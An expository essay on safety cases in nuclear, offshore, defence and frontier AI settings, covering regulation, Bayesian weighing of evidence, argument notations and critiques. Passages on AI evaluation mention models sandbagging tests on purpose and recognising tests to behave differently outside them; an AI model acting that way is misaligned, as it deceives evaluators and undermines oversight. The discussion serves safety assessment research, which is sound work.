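# Safety cases as evidence of safety and as signals of safety culture

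## What a safety case is, and how a document can be evidence or a signal

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The system may be an oil platform, a nuclear reactor, a military aircraft, a railway or, in the last few years, an AI model. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case. Someone else, most often a regulator or customer, decides whether to accept it. In parts of British industry, an operator cannot lawfully run the plant until the regulator has accepted the case.

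The obvious weakness of this arrangement is that whoever writes the case wants the system to be judged safe. An accepted safety case may give a reader good reason to think the system is safe, or it may show only that the organisation can produce a careful-looking document. Safety engineers have argued about this for years, and people who work on AI now argue about it too.

### The argument and the report

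The most widely quoted definition of a safety case comes from the British armed forces' rules for buying equipment. The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2007), better known as Defence Standard 00-56, defines it as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for one stated application and environment. ASEMS's *Safety Case*, an entry in the ministry's online glossary, takes the same definition from Issue 6, a later edition of the standard.

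A safety case covers a specific application and environment, so nobody can write one for a system in general. A contractor who shows that a helicopter is safe for flying troops overland has not yet shown that it is safe for landing on a ship.

The standard defines a safety case as an argument and uses a separate term, "safety case report", for the document. A report summarises the argument and the evidence at one point in the project, and the contractor issues new reports as the project progresses. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, a set of lecture slides from the University of York, makes the same distinction. For Kelly, the case is the whole justification together with the test reports, design information and other supporting material, and the report is a summary that refers to all of it.

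Other sources use the term more loosely. British offshore law defines a safety case as a document with certain required contents. *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), applies the term to all the documentation a nuclear operator develops to demonstrate safety. The distinction between the argument and the report matters because outsiders mostly see the report, and the quality of its writing is not a reliable guide to whether the argument is sound or has been checked.

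### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers divide a safety case into three parts. The claim is what the author asserts, the evidence is the facts the author relies on, and the argument is the explanation of why those facts are enough. Kelly calls argument without evidence "unfounded" and evidence without argument "unexplained".

Kelly illustrates the structure with an imaginary industrial control system. The top claim is that the system is safe. Nobody can test that directly, so Kelly splits it into two smaller claims, that the designers have eliminated or sufficiently reduced every identified hazard, and that they developed the software with a rigour that suits the hazards. The claim about hazards splits into three more. Hazard 1 no longer exists, hazard 2 has a probability below one in a million per year, which is the limit for catastrophic hazards, and hazard 3 has a probability below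 one in a thousand per year. These claims are specific enough for evidence to support them directly. A formal verification, meaning a mathematical proof that the software meets its specification, supports the claim about hazard 1. A fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a failure to the combinations of faults that could cause it, supports the two probabilities.

In such a case, the fault tree might use failure rates from a different model of valve, or a rigorous development process might still produce bad software. The analysts might also have missed a fourth hazard, which the claim would not cover because it is limited to *identified* hazards. Each of these is a defeater, a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. A critic can build defeaters into a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe enough or that the safety case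 fails to show that it is. Engineers cannot test every path through even a moderately large program, so the evidence in a safety case supports its top claim without ever proving it, which always leaves room for a counter-case.

### How safe is safe enough

No operator can bring risk down to zero, so the definition needs a standard for "safe". The British standard is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk is ALARP when any further reduction would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Ministry of Defence counts lost military capability as part of that sacrifice. It also sorts risks into three bands. The lowest risks are broadly acceptable, the highest are unacceptable outside exceptional circumstances, and those in between are tolerable only once they have been shown to be ALARP.

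The word "grossly" makes it harder to justify leaving out a safety measure. Suppose a fire wall would cost £2 million and would prevent an expected £1 million of harm over a platform's life. The operator could leave it out under an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Under ALARP, the operator has to argue that two to one is a gross disproportion, which is much harder. The idea goes back to a 1949 judgment about a coal mine, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. Nobody has since fixed the ratio at which disproportion becomes gross, so the operator has to make a judgement and defend it in the safety case.

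ALARP belongs to goal-setting regulation, in which the rules state the outcome and the operator has to show how to reach it. The older style is prescriptive. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in the north of England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament responded with a prescriptive rule that required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. It is a good rule, and an inspector can enforce it by counting shafts.

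Prescriptive rules work less well when every plant is different and the technology changes faster than the rules. In *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Baily (1996), an inspector of offshore installations, gives the case for setting goals instead: it makes clear that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and it leaves operators free to find their own solutions. But the inspector then has to judge an argument, written by people who know the plant better, rather than check a simple fact such as the number of shafts. Kelly lists this "knowledge imbalance" among the motives for having safety cases, since an explicit argument at least lets a regulator examine the developers' reasoning, though the same imbalance makes a weak argument hard to spot.

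### From Windscale to Piper Alpha

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the reactor fire at Windscale in 1957. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 then set the basis for licensing that still applies. According to *Legal framework of nuclear power*, a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, the regulator assesses the site, the nature of the installation, and whether the applicant's organisation is capable and has the necessary resources. So from early on the regulator judged the operator as well as the installation. Today a standard condition of every licence requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety.

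The early nuclear safety cases were narratives about a design. In the late 1970s Britain considered buying an American type of reactor that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and engineers found no good way to fit computers into the narrative. So they required an explicit argument from the evidence to the safety goals.

The destruction of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988 made safety cases famous. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the disaster most likely began when one crew took a pump out of service for maintenance and another crew, unaware that its safety valve was missing, tried to start it. Gas liquids leaked and exploded. The fire then burst the pipelines that linked Piper Alpha to neighbouring platforms, and the gas that escaped from them fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

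Cullen's report, published on 12 November 1990, made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them (Barrell, 1992, *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*). Barrell wrote this while head of offshore safety at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. The first recommendation was that operators should have to submit a safety case to the regulator for each of their installations (quoted in Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Cullen wanted operators to write the safety cases themselves so that they would work through their own hazards.

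Parliament received the resulting rules, *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1992), just over two years after the report. Ministers made them on 16 November 1992, and most came into force on 31 May 1993. Existing platforms had longer to comply. In *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), HSE told the industry that operating any installation on the British continental shelf after 30 November 1995 would be unlawful unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

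### What a regulator does with a case

The 1992 rules have successors, and these show the machinery in some detail. Under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015), in the form in which they came into force, the operator of a new production platform must send in the safety case at least six months before starting up, unless the authority allows a shorter period. The operator may not start until the authority, which is HSE and the responsible minister acting jointly, has accepted it. The case has to contain enough detail to demonstrate, among other things, that the operator

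- has identified all hazards that could cause a major accident,
- has evaluated the risks and has taken, or will take, suitable measures to control them,
- runs a management system adequate to keep the installation within the law, contractors included,
- has arrangements for audit by people sufficiently independent of that system.

An independent verifier, who must be competent and outside the relevant management, examines the equipment that prevents or limits major accidents. The operator must also consider any reservations the verifier has, and then state that the record of this equipment and the scheme for maintaining it are suitable.

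After the authority accepts a safety case, the operator must review it thoroughly at least every five years and send the authority a summary of the results. Material changes to the case take effect only after the authority accepts them, and the authority can order revisions at any time if it explains why. Baily adds that the 1992 regulations made it an offence to depart from an accepted case, which made the safeguards an operator described in its case legally enforceable. HSE's inspectors also used the cases to draw up a rolling three-year inspection plan for each installation.

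ONR similarly tells nuclear inspectors to check that the operator has identified every requirement in the safety case that somebody must carry out on the plant, such as operating limits and maintenance schedules, and has a way of tracking each one until it is implemented. But according to the guide, the primary purpose of a safety case is to inform the operator, who needs it to manage the facility safely, and convincing the regulator is secondary.

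In defence, the reader is the customer. The contractor and a responsible official in the Ministry of Defence have to agree that the evidence is sufficient, and the ministry requires the contractor to keep collecting data from service and to investigate anything that might refute the case. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's procedure for its project teams, also recommends safety cases partly because courts give more weight to written evidence than to spoken testimony, and partly because written records make up for high staff turnover. These are sensible reasons for having a document, but not for believing that the aircraft is safe.

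### Safety culture, and the arrival of AI

Safety culture is the shared attitudes and habits that decide how seriously an organisation treats safety in practice, and so how it behaves when no inspector is present. The phrase entered official use in 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in its report on that April's Chernobyl reactor accident. In 1991 the panel defined safety culture as the combination of characteristics and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that ensures nuclear safety issues get the attention they deserve as an overriding priority. The opposite condition is called paper safety, meaning documentation that satisfies a requirement without changing or testing the system. British engineers have worried about it especially since 2006, when a Royal Air Force Nimrod that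 had a safety case caught fire in the air and crashed.

In about 2024, AI companies began using the term "safety case" for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Much of the evidence comes from evaluations, which test what a model can do (such as help a novice make a weapon) or what it tends to do (such as cheat on a task when it could get away with it). Misalignment, a model's pursuit of aims or use of means that its developers did not intend, is a hazard with no close counterpart on an oil platform. Some of the documents have other names. For example, Anthropic, a leading developer, periodically publishes a risk report, close in form to a safety case, in which it argues for a judgment of how large the catastrophic risk from its models is.

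### How much an accepted case tells its reader

An accepted safety case is evidence that a system is safe to the extent that such a case is more likely to exist and be accepted when the system is safe than when it is not. If unsafe systems had accepted cases as often as safe ones, a reader would learn nothing about safety from the acceptance, however long or well written the document was.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, makes this exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

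odds of safety after acceptance = odds of safety before × likelihood ratio

The evidential weight of a safety case's acceptance is the likelihood ratio, the probability of acceptance if the system is safe divided by the probability of acceptance if it is unsafe.

In an invented example, a reader thinks, before seeing any case, that there is a 90% chance that a system is safe, which is odds of 9 to 1. Safe systems get an accepted case 95% of the time, and unsafe systems get one 80% of the time because the reviewers are lenient or overworked. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.19, so an accepted case raises the odds from 9 to about 10.7. However much work went into the case, it raises the reader's probability of safety only from 90% to about 91%.

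If stricter reviewers let only 10% of unsafe systems through, the ratio becomes 9.5, the odds rise to 85.5, and the probability of safety rises to about 99%. Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe, and 855 of those get an accepted case. The lenient reviewers also accept cases for 80 of the 100 unsafe systems, so about one in twelve accepted systems is unsafe. The strict reviewers accept cases for only 10 of the unsafe systems, which lowers the share to about one in 87.

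| Unsafe systems that get an accepted case | Likelihood ratio | Chance of safety after acceptance | Chance of safety if there is no accepted case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 80% | 1.19 | 91% | 69% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 99% | 33% |

As the last column shows, a system's failure to get an accepted case is alarming where review is strict, less alarming where review is lenient, and uninformative where review does not discriminate at all between safe and unsafe systems. If failure to get a case accepted is uninformative, acceptance is too.

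Safe systems have the same 95% chance of getting through in every row, so the rows differ only in how often an unsafe system gets through. A reader cannot find that percentage in the safety case, because it depends on who reviewed the case, what they had access to, and whether they could reject it.

Under the Ministry of Defence standard, a system counts as safe only when somebody has *demonstrated* that its risk is low enough. That definition is reasonable for a contract, but it would be circular here, because the demonstration would be part of the claim it is supposed to support. "Safe" in the formula has to mean that the risk is acceptably low, whether or not anyone has shown it.

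Real figures for the ratio are hard to find, and the number of refusals is a misleading substitute. HSE accepted 225 safety cases for existing offshore installations by the deadline of November 1995 and, Baily reports, refused none. It accepted many of them only after operators had committed to major improvements. If inspectors got dangerous platforms repaired, they had no need to refuse those cases, and the review raised the share of safe platforms in a way that the number of refusals doesn't measure. The lack of refusals therefore doesn't show that reviewers let everything through, which would make the ratio 1. But HSE also accepted many cases while some of the promised work was unfinished, and Baily lists delivery of the improvements first among the remaining challenges, so we can't tell from the 225 acceptances whether the regime was very good or rather poor.

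A reader who has the safety case itself, not just the news that it was accepted, can also ask how likely each result in it would be if the system were unsafe. Two independent tests with likelihood ratios of 3 each have a combined ratio of 9, but if both rest on the same mistaken assumption, the combined ratio is little more than 3. The defence standard requires contractors to supply diverse evidence so that one error does not invalidate the whole argument.

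### Signals

A signal, by contrast, is an action from which outsiders can learn something about the *organisation*, because a careless organisation would find it harder to copy. Paying a hostile expert to attack one's own safety case and publishing the results is a plausible signal. Stating that safety is the company's highest priority is a poor one, because any company can say so.

The same arithmetic applies to the question of whether an operator is careful. Suppose half of all operators are careful, and 80% of careful operators publish a detailed safety case, compared with 20% of careless ones. Publishing one is then a strong signal of carefulness, with a likelihood ratio of 4, and a reader who sees such a case should raise the probability that the operator is careful from 50% to 80%.

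A safety case can make a reader much more confident that the operator is careful but only slightly more confident that the system is safe. Suppose careful operators' systems are safe 95% of the time and careless operators' systems 85% of the time, which averages to the same 90% as before. If the case bears on safety only through what it reveals about its author, it raises the chance that this particular system is safe from 90% to 93%. The size of that increase depends on how closely care and safety are linked in the industry, which is an empirical question and may well have different answers for oil platforms and AI models.

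A safety case can be both evidence and a signal if it reports that the system passed a demanding test that an unsafe system would probably have failed and a careless company would not have paid for. The evidence can also be unfavorable when the signal is favorable. Suppose an operator admits in its published safety case that one serious hazard on its platform is not yet under control. Outsiders should think worse of the platform but better of the operator, because careless operators seldom volunteer such information.

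## The view that a safety case is evidence of safety

Many of the engineers who shaped modern safety cases think that a well-made one justifies the belief that a system is safe. They include Tim Kelly at the University of York, Robin Bloomfield and Peter Bishop at the London consultancy Adelard, and John Rushby at SRI International, a research institute in California. They know that operators write bad safety cases, but they think a competent reader can tell a good case from a bad one by examining its reasoning. In their view, a reader who has looked hard for flaws and found none that matter is entitled to believe the conclusion.

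*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) applies this view to AI. It treats a safety case as above all an argument about outcomes. A developer may truthfully report that it ran the best available tests and followed its own safety framework, the policy by which it manages risks from its models, without giving anyone a reason to think the model is safe enough. The developer must also explain why a model that passes those tests would not cause a catastrophe. The paper puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has backed safety cases since 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

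### What a pile of test results hides

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give an example based on the random testing used in some nuclear safety cases. An analyst has a report that a system passed N tests and wants to conclude that the system is reliable. Such a report is very likely even if the system is unreliable, because almost any system will eventually pass N tests if nobody counts the failures. The analyst therefore needs the stronger claim that the system handled N demands in a row without failing and had no other failures.

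The test oracle, which is whatever decides whether each test result was correct, may also have been wrong. The software tested may not be the software that goes into the plant. Someone could read through a folder of passed tests without considering these possibilities, but a person who has to write down *why* the passes support the claim would find them hard to ignore.

Buhl and colleagues note that an explicit argument also shows what else is in doubt when one piece of evidence fails, and helps people who disagree find the step they disagree about. Weaver, Despotou and colleagues add in *Combining Software Evidence* that developers can use the argument to work out which evidence they need, and reviewers can use it to check whether the evidence is complete. These are reasons to expect safety cases to work. However, Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they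 do, although most practitioners believe it.

### Two notations

Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The two common notations are Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard, and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York. Both emerged in the 1990s.

A CAE diagram has three kinds of node, for claims, arguments and evidence, with an argument node between each claim and whatever supports it. The two main kinds of argument are *decomposition* and *substitution*. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when an engineer argues that a plant is safe because each of its hazards is under control. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something related, as when an evaluator infers that a model is bad at finding software flaws because it failed a test of finding them. Each argument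 needs a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the step to work. For the plant, the side-claim is that the list of hazards is complete, and for the model it is that the test resembles the real task.

GSN has the same basic structure but calls a claim a goal, an argument a strategy and evidence a solution. It adds separate nodes for context, assumptions and justifications, and uses one kind of connector for support and another for context. A justification, drawn as an oval marked with a J, gives the reason for thinking a strategy is valid. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) treats that reason as essential because confidence in a conclusion depends on confidence in the justification as well as in the premises.

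In both notations, a parent claim is true if its sub-claims and side-claim are true, and it can then support the claim above it. If a sub-claim or side-claim fails, every claim that depends on it loses its support, even if the evidence elsewhere in the tree is good.

### From a hacking test to a claim of safety

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) uses CAE to set out how a developer could argue that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Four of the seven authors worked at the Institute. The template uses an inability argument, meaning that the model could not do the dangerous thing even without safeguards. If the model could do it, the developer would have to argue instead that the safeguards hold, or that the model can be relied on not to do it. The template describes a hypothetical system, so it has places for test results but no results.

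The top claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet evaluate a numerical threshold reliably for frontier AI. They divide the claim by type of risk, such as cyber attacks, biological and other weapons, and loss of control over the model. This division works only if the list includes every major type of risk. The risks must also be acceptable in total, since several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one.

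The cyber claim then divides into conventional and novel attacks. Conventional attacks use techniques that defenders already see, so a developer can list them and test for them. Nobody can test for attacks that do not exist yet, so the claim about novel attacks rests on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and an emergency plan for taking the model offline. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) stresses that in other industries a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning, and this branch of the template comes closest to that practice. Goemans and colleagues name two defeaters for the claim about novel attacks. Harm could come faster than anyone can respond, and a developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its product. A developer that has released its model for anyone to download cannot withdraw it at all.

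For conventional attacks, the developer draws up risk models that each combine an attacker, a method and a target. In the template's main example, the attacker is a "technical non-expert", such as a data analyst with a budget of $1,000 and several weeks to work. The method is finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and the target is critical national infrastructure, such as the energy supply. The developer claims that the AI model cannot raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", who has one to three years of professional experience. Developers need to test at least the easiest risk models, on the reasoning that an AI model that cannot help with simple attacks probably cannot help with harder ones. The argument depends on this being true of the AI model in question, but AI models are often good at some hard tasks and bad at easier ones. The risk models also have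 to cover the attacks that matter, and governments keep some of those secret.

A developer cannot let a model attack a real power grid, so it tests the model on proxy tasks. Here the tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. They must be close enough to a real attack that a model that fails them could not give real help with one. To set the pass mark correctly, the developer must also find out how non-experts and apprentices score without the model. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators under commercial pressure might pick tasks the model is bad at, and that scoring skills separately can miss what they achieve in combination.

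Finally, the evaluators run the tests, and a low score supports the claim only if they got the best out of the model. They may have tried less hard than a real attacker, who would have given the model better prompts, software tools and extra training. The model may also have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were very unlikely to be capable of this, but that doesn't justify assuming the same of the models of 2026. Their main check on both problems is fine-tuning, in which evaluators train the model further on examples of the task done well to make a hidden ability more likely to show. The check can fail if the examples are poor, or if a hostile state has better ones.

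So a score on a set of hacking puzzles supports the claim at the top only if all these conditions hold. The diagram also shows critics where the argument is weakest. One side-claim is that only the choice of proxy tasks and their pass mark need checking, and another is that low effort and sandbagging are the only ways to underestimate a model. Goemans and colleagues offer no evidence for either and label both as assumptions. A table of test scores would have relied on the same two assumptions, but nobody would have had to state them. Goemans and colleagues call uncertainty about completeness perhaps the core challenge for AI safety cases.

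### Assurance 2.0

The template treats each claim as either true or false, and Goemans and colleagues leave open how sure a reader should be. In their Assurance 2.0 framework, Bloomfield and Rushby try to settle what a reader should demand.

In many safety cases the sub-claims only make the parent claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want them to guarantee it wherever possible, because a step without that guarantee leaves a doubt unstated. In Kelly's imaginary control system, the engineers would have to add a side-claim, with its own evidence, that there is no fourth hazard. When engineers cannot yet say what is missing from a step, they add a side-claim such as "something missing here" and leave it unsupported as a reminder. The framework also allows only five kinds of step: splitting a claim into parts, substituting a related claim, making a vague claim precise, calculating one quantity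 from others, and bringing in evidence.

The finished argument should support *indefeasible* confidence. According to *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022), developers reach this standard when they have answered all reasonable objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This falls short of certainty. For example, engineers may have good reasons to design a spacecraft to tolerate two faults, but three could still occur. Someone must have considered that risk, judged it acceptable and recorded the judgment.

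Developers therefore have to look for defeaters as systematically as they look for hazards. An *undercutting* defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim or is irrelevant to it, while a *rebutting* defeater is evidence that the claim is false. Bloomfield and Rushby want both kinds recorded along with the answers to them, and they suggest that a separate team might write a full counter-case. They worry about confirmation bias, since people whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to interpret the evidence as showing that it is.

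Bloomfield and Rushby also want to move specialist knowledge out of the argument and into separate *theories*. They borrow an example from Michael Holloway, a safety researcher at NASA, in which a teenager asks his father whether his friend Tim may drive him to a game. The father might want to know that Tim is legally qualified, has had no accidents, has a reputation for careful driving and has nothing going on in his life that would distract him. These conditions all seem sensible, but the list doesn't explain why it has these four and no others. Bloomfield and Rushby would have experts on young drivers explain that in a theory, supported by statistics, that other specialists could review and other parents could reuse. The safety case would then only have to show that the theory is credible and that it applies to Tim. The cyber template badly needs a theory of this kind to establish which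 capture-the-flag results predict an ability to help real attackers.

### How much a piece of evidence weighs

At the bottom of the tree, logic gives out and somebody has to judge whether the evidence is good enough. The probability that the claim is true given the evidence is a poor measure, since it may be high only because the reader already believed the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby turn instead to *confirmation measures*, which philosophers and statisticians devised to capture how much the evidence itself contributes. One that they recommend, published by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim in 1952, is

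weight = [P(E | C) − P(E | not C)] ÷ [P(E | C) + P(E | not C)]

where P(E | C) and P(E | not C) are the two probabilities that make up the likelihood ratio, those of seeing the evidence if the claim is true and if it is false. The formula puts the comparison on a scale from −1 to 1. Zero means that the evidence is worthless and a negative number means that it counts against the claim.

The weight of a low score depends on how much effort the evaluators made, as an example with invented numbers shows. The claim is that a model cannot help a non-expert to hack. If the claim is true, the model scores below the pass mark 95% of the time. If the claim is false but the evaluators made little effort, the model still scores below the pass mark 60% of the time, so a low score has a weight of (0.95 − 0.60) ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 0.23. If the evaluators add tools and fine-tuning, so that a capable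 model scores below the pass mark only 5% of the time, the same low score has a weight of (0.95 − 0.05) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05), or 0.9.

Bloomfield and Rushby rarely want numbers here. "Low", "medium" and "high" will usually do, provided the assessor has seriously considered how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. In one of their examples, the evidence that a test oracle is sound is that it worked well on the previous version of the system. However strong this evidence looks, it does not support the claim if the requirements have changed since then and nobody knows more about how the oracle works, because the oracle might have done just as well on the old version whether or not it is sound for the new one.

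Assurance 2.0 also separates what the evidence is from what it means. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in bombers that had returned from missions, to decide where to add armour. It found 1.73 holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the engines needed the armour more, because planes hit heavily there had not come back to be counted. The count was accurate, but it would have been a mistake to infer from it that the fuselage needed more armour. Under Assurance 2.0, an analyst would have to write out and defend that inference.

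The same reasoning favours diverse evidence. Once a program has passed a thousand tests, nobody is surprised when it passes a few more of the same kind, so those tests add little. An analysis of the code itself could still find a fault, so a clean result from it is worth more.

### Can the whole argument have a number?

If each piece of evidence can have a weight, the weights might be combined into a single figure for confidence that the system is safe, such as 97%. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), a NASA report, examined twelve proposals for doing this. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one thing depends on others. Six used Dempster–Shafer theory or a relative of it, which tracks ignorance separately from disbelief, and one used a weighted average. Most of the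 proposers had tested their method only on a worked example that gave a plausible answer.

Graydon and Holloway used the proposers' own examples where they could, changed the inputs and looked for absurd results. They found such results for nine of the twelve methods. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) report counterexamples for all twelve, but Graydon and Holloway's table lists none for three of them. In one example, a system is safe if its designers have eliminated hazards A and B and the list of hazards is complete. With 85% confidence in the list, the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system is safe. Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.01%, which meant the designers had almost certainly missed something. Confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%.

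Other methods went wrong by averaging across sub-claims. If nineteen sub-claims are strong and one is very weak, the average is still high, even though a single uncontrolled hazard can destroy a plant. An author can also raise the average by redrawing the diagram. Two sub-claims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%, but splitting the stronger one into ten sub-claims at 95% each raises the average to 90.9%.

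These results seriously weaken the case for judging a system's safety by a calculated score, but they do much less to weaken the broader view that a safety case can justify belief in safety. Bloomfield and Rushby had never proposed basing the decision on a score, and their 2022 report argues that confidence cannot be reduced to any single measurement. They say reviewers should first decide, yes or no, whether the argument is sound and whether anyone has found a defeater that still stands. Only an argument that passes gets a number, which then helps with narrower questions such as where to direct the next month's effort. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies this approach to the hazard example. No reviewer could accept as true a side-claim that has a 0.01% chance of being true, so the argument would fail before anyone calculated a score.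 If someone calculated one anyway, Bloomfield and Rushby's method would give 0.009%.

They have also had to withdraw one of their own methods, which multiplied the confidence in each sub-claim to get the confidence in the parent claim. This is correct when the sub-claims are independent and all of them are necessary. But twenty such sub-claims at 95% each give a parent claim just 36%, and a large safety case has far more than twenty. Their calculation now depends on how the sub-claims relate, for instance whether they address separate concerns or the same concern in different ways. The new method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but this is a less demanding test than the controlled experiments or historical studies that Graydon and Holloway asked for.

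People can also interpret verbal statements of confidence differently. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, decision-makers understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways, with disastrous results. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) offers a middle course, a small programming language in which assessors state their confidence in vague but meaningful terms and the computer combines them by rules that anyone can inspect. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett and colleagues, 2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a case about cyber misuse of AI. Barrett and colleagues expect the method to help with comparisons even if it cannot give an absolute probability for the top claim. Rushby notes that an outside review has since applied it to a Google DeepMind safety case. Few working engineers have adopted Assurance 2.0. Barrett and colleagues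 cite a study of 19 practitioners in which no more than two named it as a way of gaining confidence.

The qualitative reply is right that an engineer can know an argument is bad without having a formula for how bad. But it relies mostly on human judgment of soundness. If reviewers accept a weak side-claim, they may notice the weakness when they see the numbers later, and return to the argument. Assessors or other experts estimate those numbers, though, and people who wrongly trust a side-claim will give it a high estimate.

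### What tests of a black box cannot show

Even excellent reviewers can conclude only so much from test results if they have no other evidence. The usual limit for catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems is about one in a billion hours of flight. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for something like a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without a failure.

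The confirmation measure shows why shorter tests barely help. If failures come at random at a steady rate, a system that meets the limit has a 99.999% chance of passing a 10,000-hour test, while one with a failure rate a thousand times the limit still has a 99% chance. A perfect result has a weight of only about 0.005 for telling these two systems apart, so more than a year of running without failure is almost no evidence about whether the system meets the limit.

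AI developers may face a similar problem. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, and a million copies would accumulate a billion hours in about six weeks. But statistical testing works only if the tests match the conditions of use. Attackers look for conditions that the testers did not try, and a model that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

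Regulators certify aircraft anyway, because they consider the design as well as the test results. Engineers know how the parts work and why the design should tolerate their failures, and they can check the software against its specification. This may make them, say, 99% confident that a program contains no critical fault. If that confidence is justified, the chance that the program ever fails critically is at most 1%, however long it runs. Failure-free service can then reduce the remaining doubt, even though tests alone could never have established such confidence.

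In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby write that a safety case cannot create the reasons why a system is safe; it can only set out reasons that were already in the design. Systems built by machine learning may have no such reasons, because they lack the structure that would provide them. Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems from a Dependability Perspective* (2024) addresses this problem by placing the AI where it needs little or no trust. As Goemans and colleagues summarise it, simpler systems oversee and safeguard what the AI does.

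If an AI controls a pump, for example, a short conventional program could block any command that would raise the pressure above a fixed limit. The safety case would then mostly concern that program, which engineers can understand completely. It is much less clear what short program could block dangerous answers from a general-purpose model asked about computer security. A system that can recognise those answers may be nearly as hard to understand as the model itself.

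## The view that safety cases are mostly paperwork

Defenders of safety cases rely on somebody to search hard for the flaws, but critics doubt that this usually happens. They think an accepted case mostly shows that an organisation can produce the required document, and some think that producing it can make the system less safe. They give several explanations for these failings, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

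### Asking engineers to show that it is safe

The best-known critic is Nancy Leveson, a professor of aerospace engineering at MIT who has helped investigate several major accidents. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she objects to asking engineers to argue that a system is safe. The task invites confirmation bias, which affects both what evidence people look for and how they interpret it, even when they are honest and competent. She would instead ask the engineers to show that the system is *unsafe*, by starting from the accidents they want to prevent and looking for ways the system could cause them.

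The bias is worse when assurance comes after the design work. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists after-the-fact assurance separately among Leveson's complaints. In a 2023 article in *Communications of the ACM*, Leveson and John Thomas explain that engineers who validate a design late have a strong incentive to look for a small patch they can argue is "safe enough", because the better solution would mean redoing finished work.

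Experiments have found confirmation bias in related engineering work. In *A controlled experiment on time pressure and confirmation bias*, 42 graduate students designed software tests from a written specification. They wrote significantly more tests of the specified behaviour than tests of anything outside it. This is indirect evidence about safety cases, because students testing software are doing a different task from engineers arguing that a reactor is safe. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, studied safety arguments more directly, with an experiment on whether the notation people use influences an argument's structure. Hobbs (2019), in *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, described the result only as "some evidence" that Goal Structuring Notation leads to confirmation bias.

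In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) answered Leveson by citing a study. By Ladkin's account, it found that confirmation bias played no role in people's ability to spot logical fallacies. Even if that is right, it answers only part of Leveson's complaint, which is about which evidence engineers collect as well as how they judge it. A reviewer could spot every fallacy in a safety case and still not know that nobody had run a particular test.

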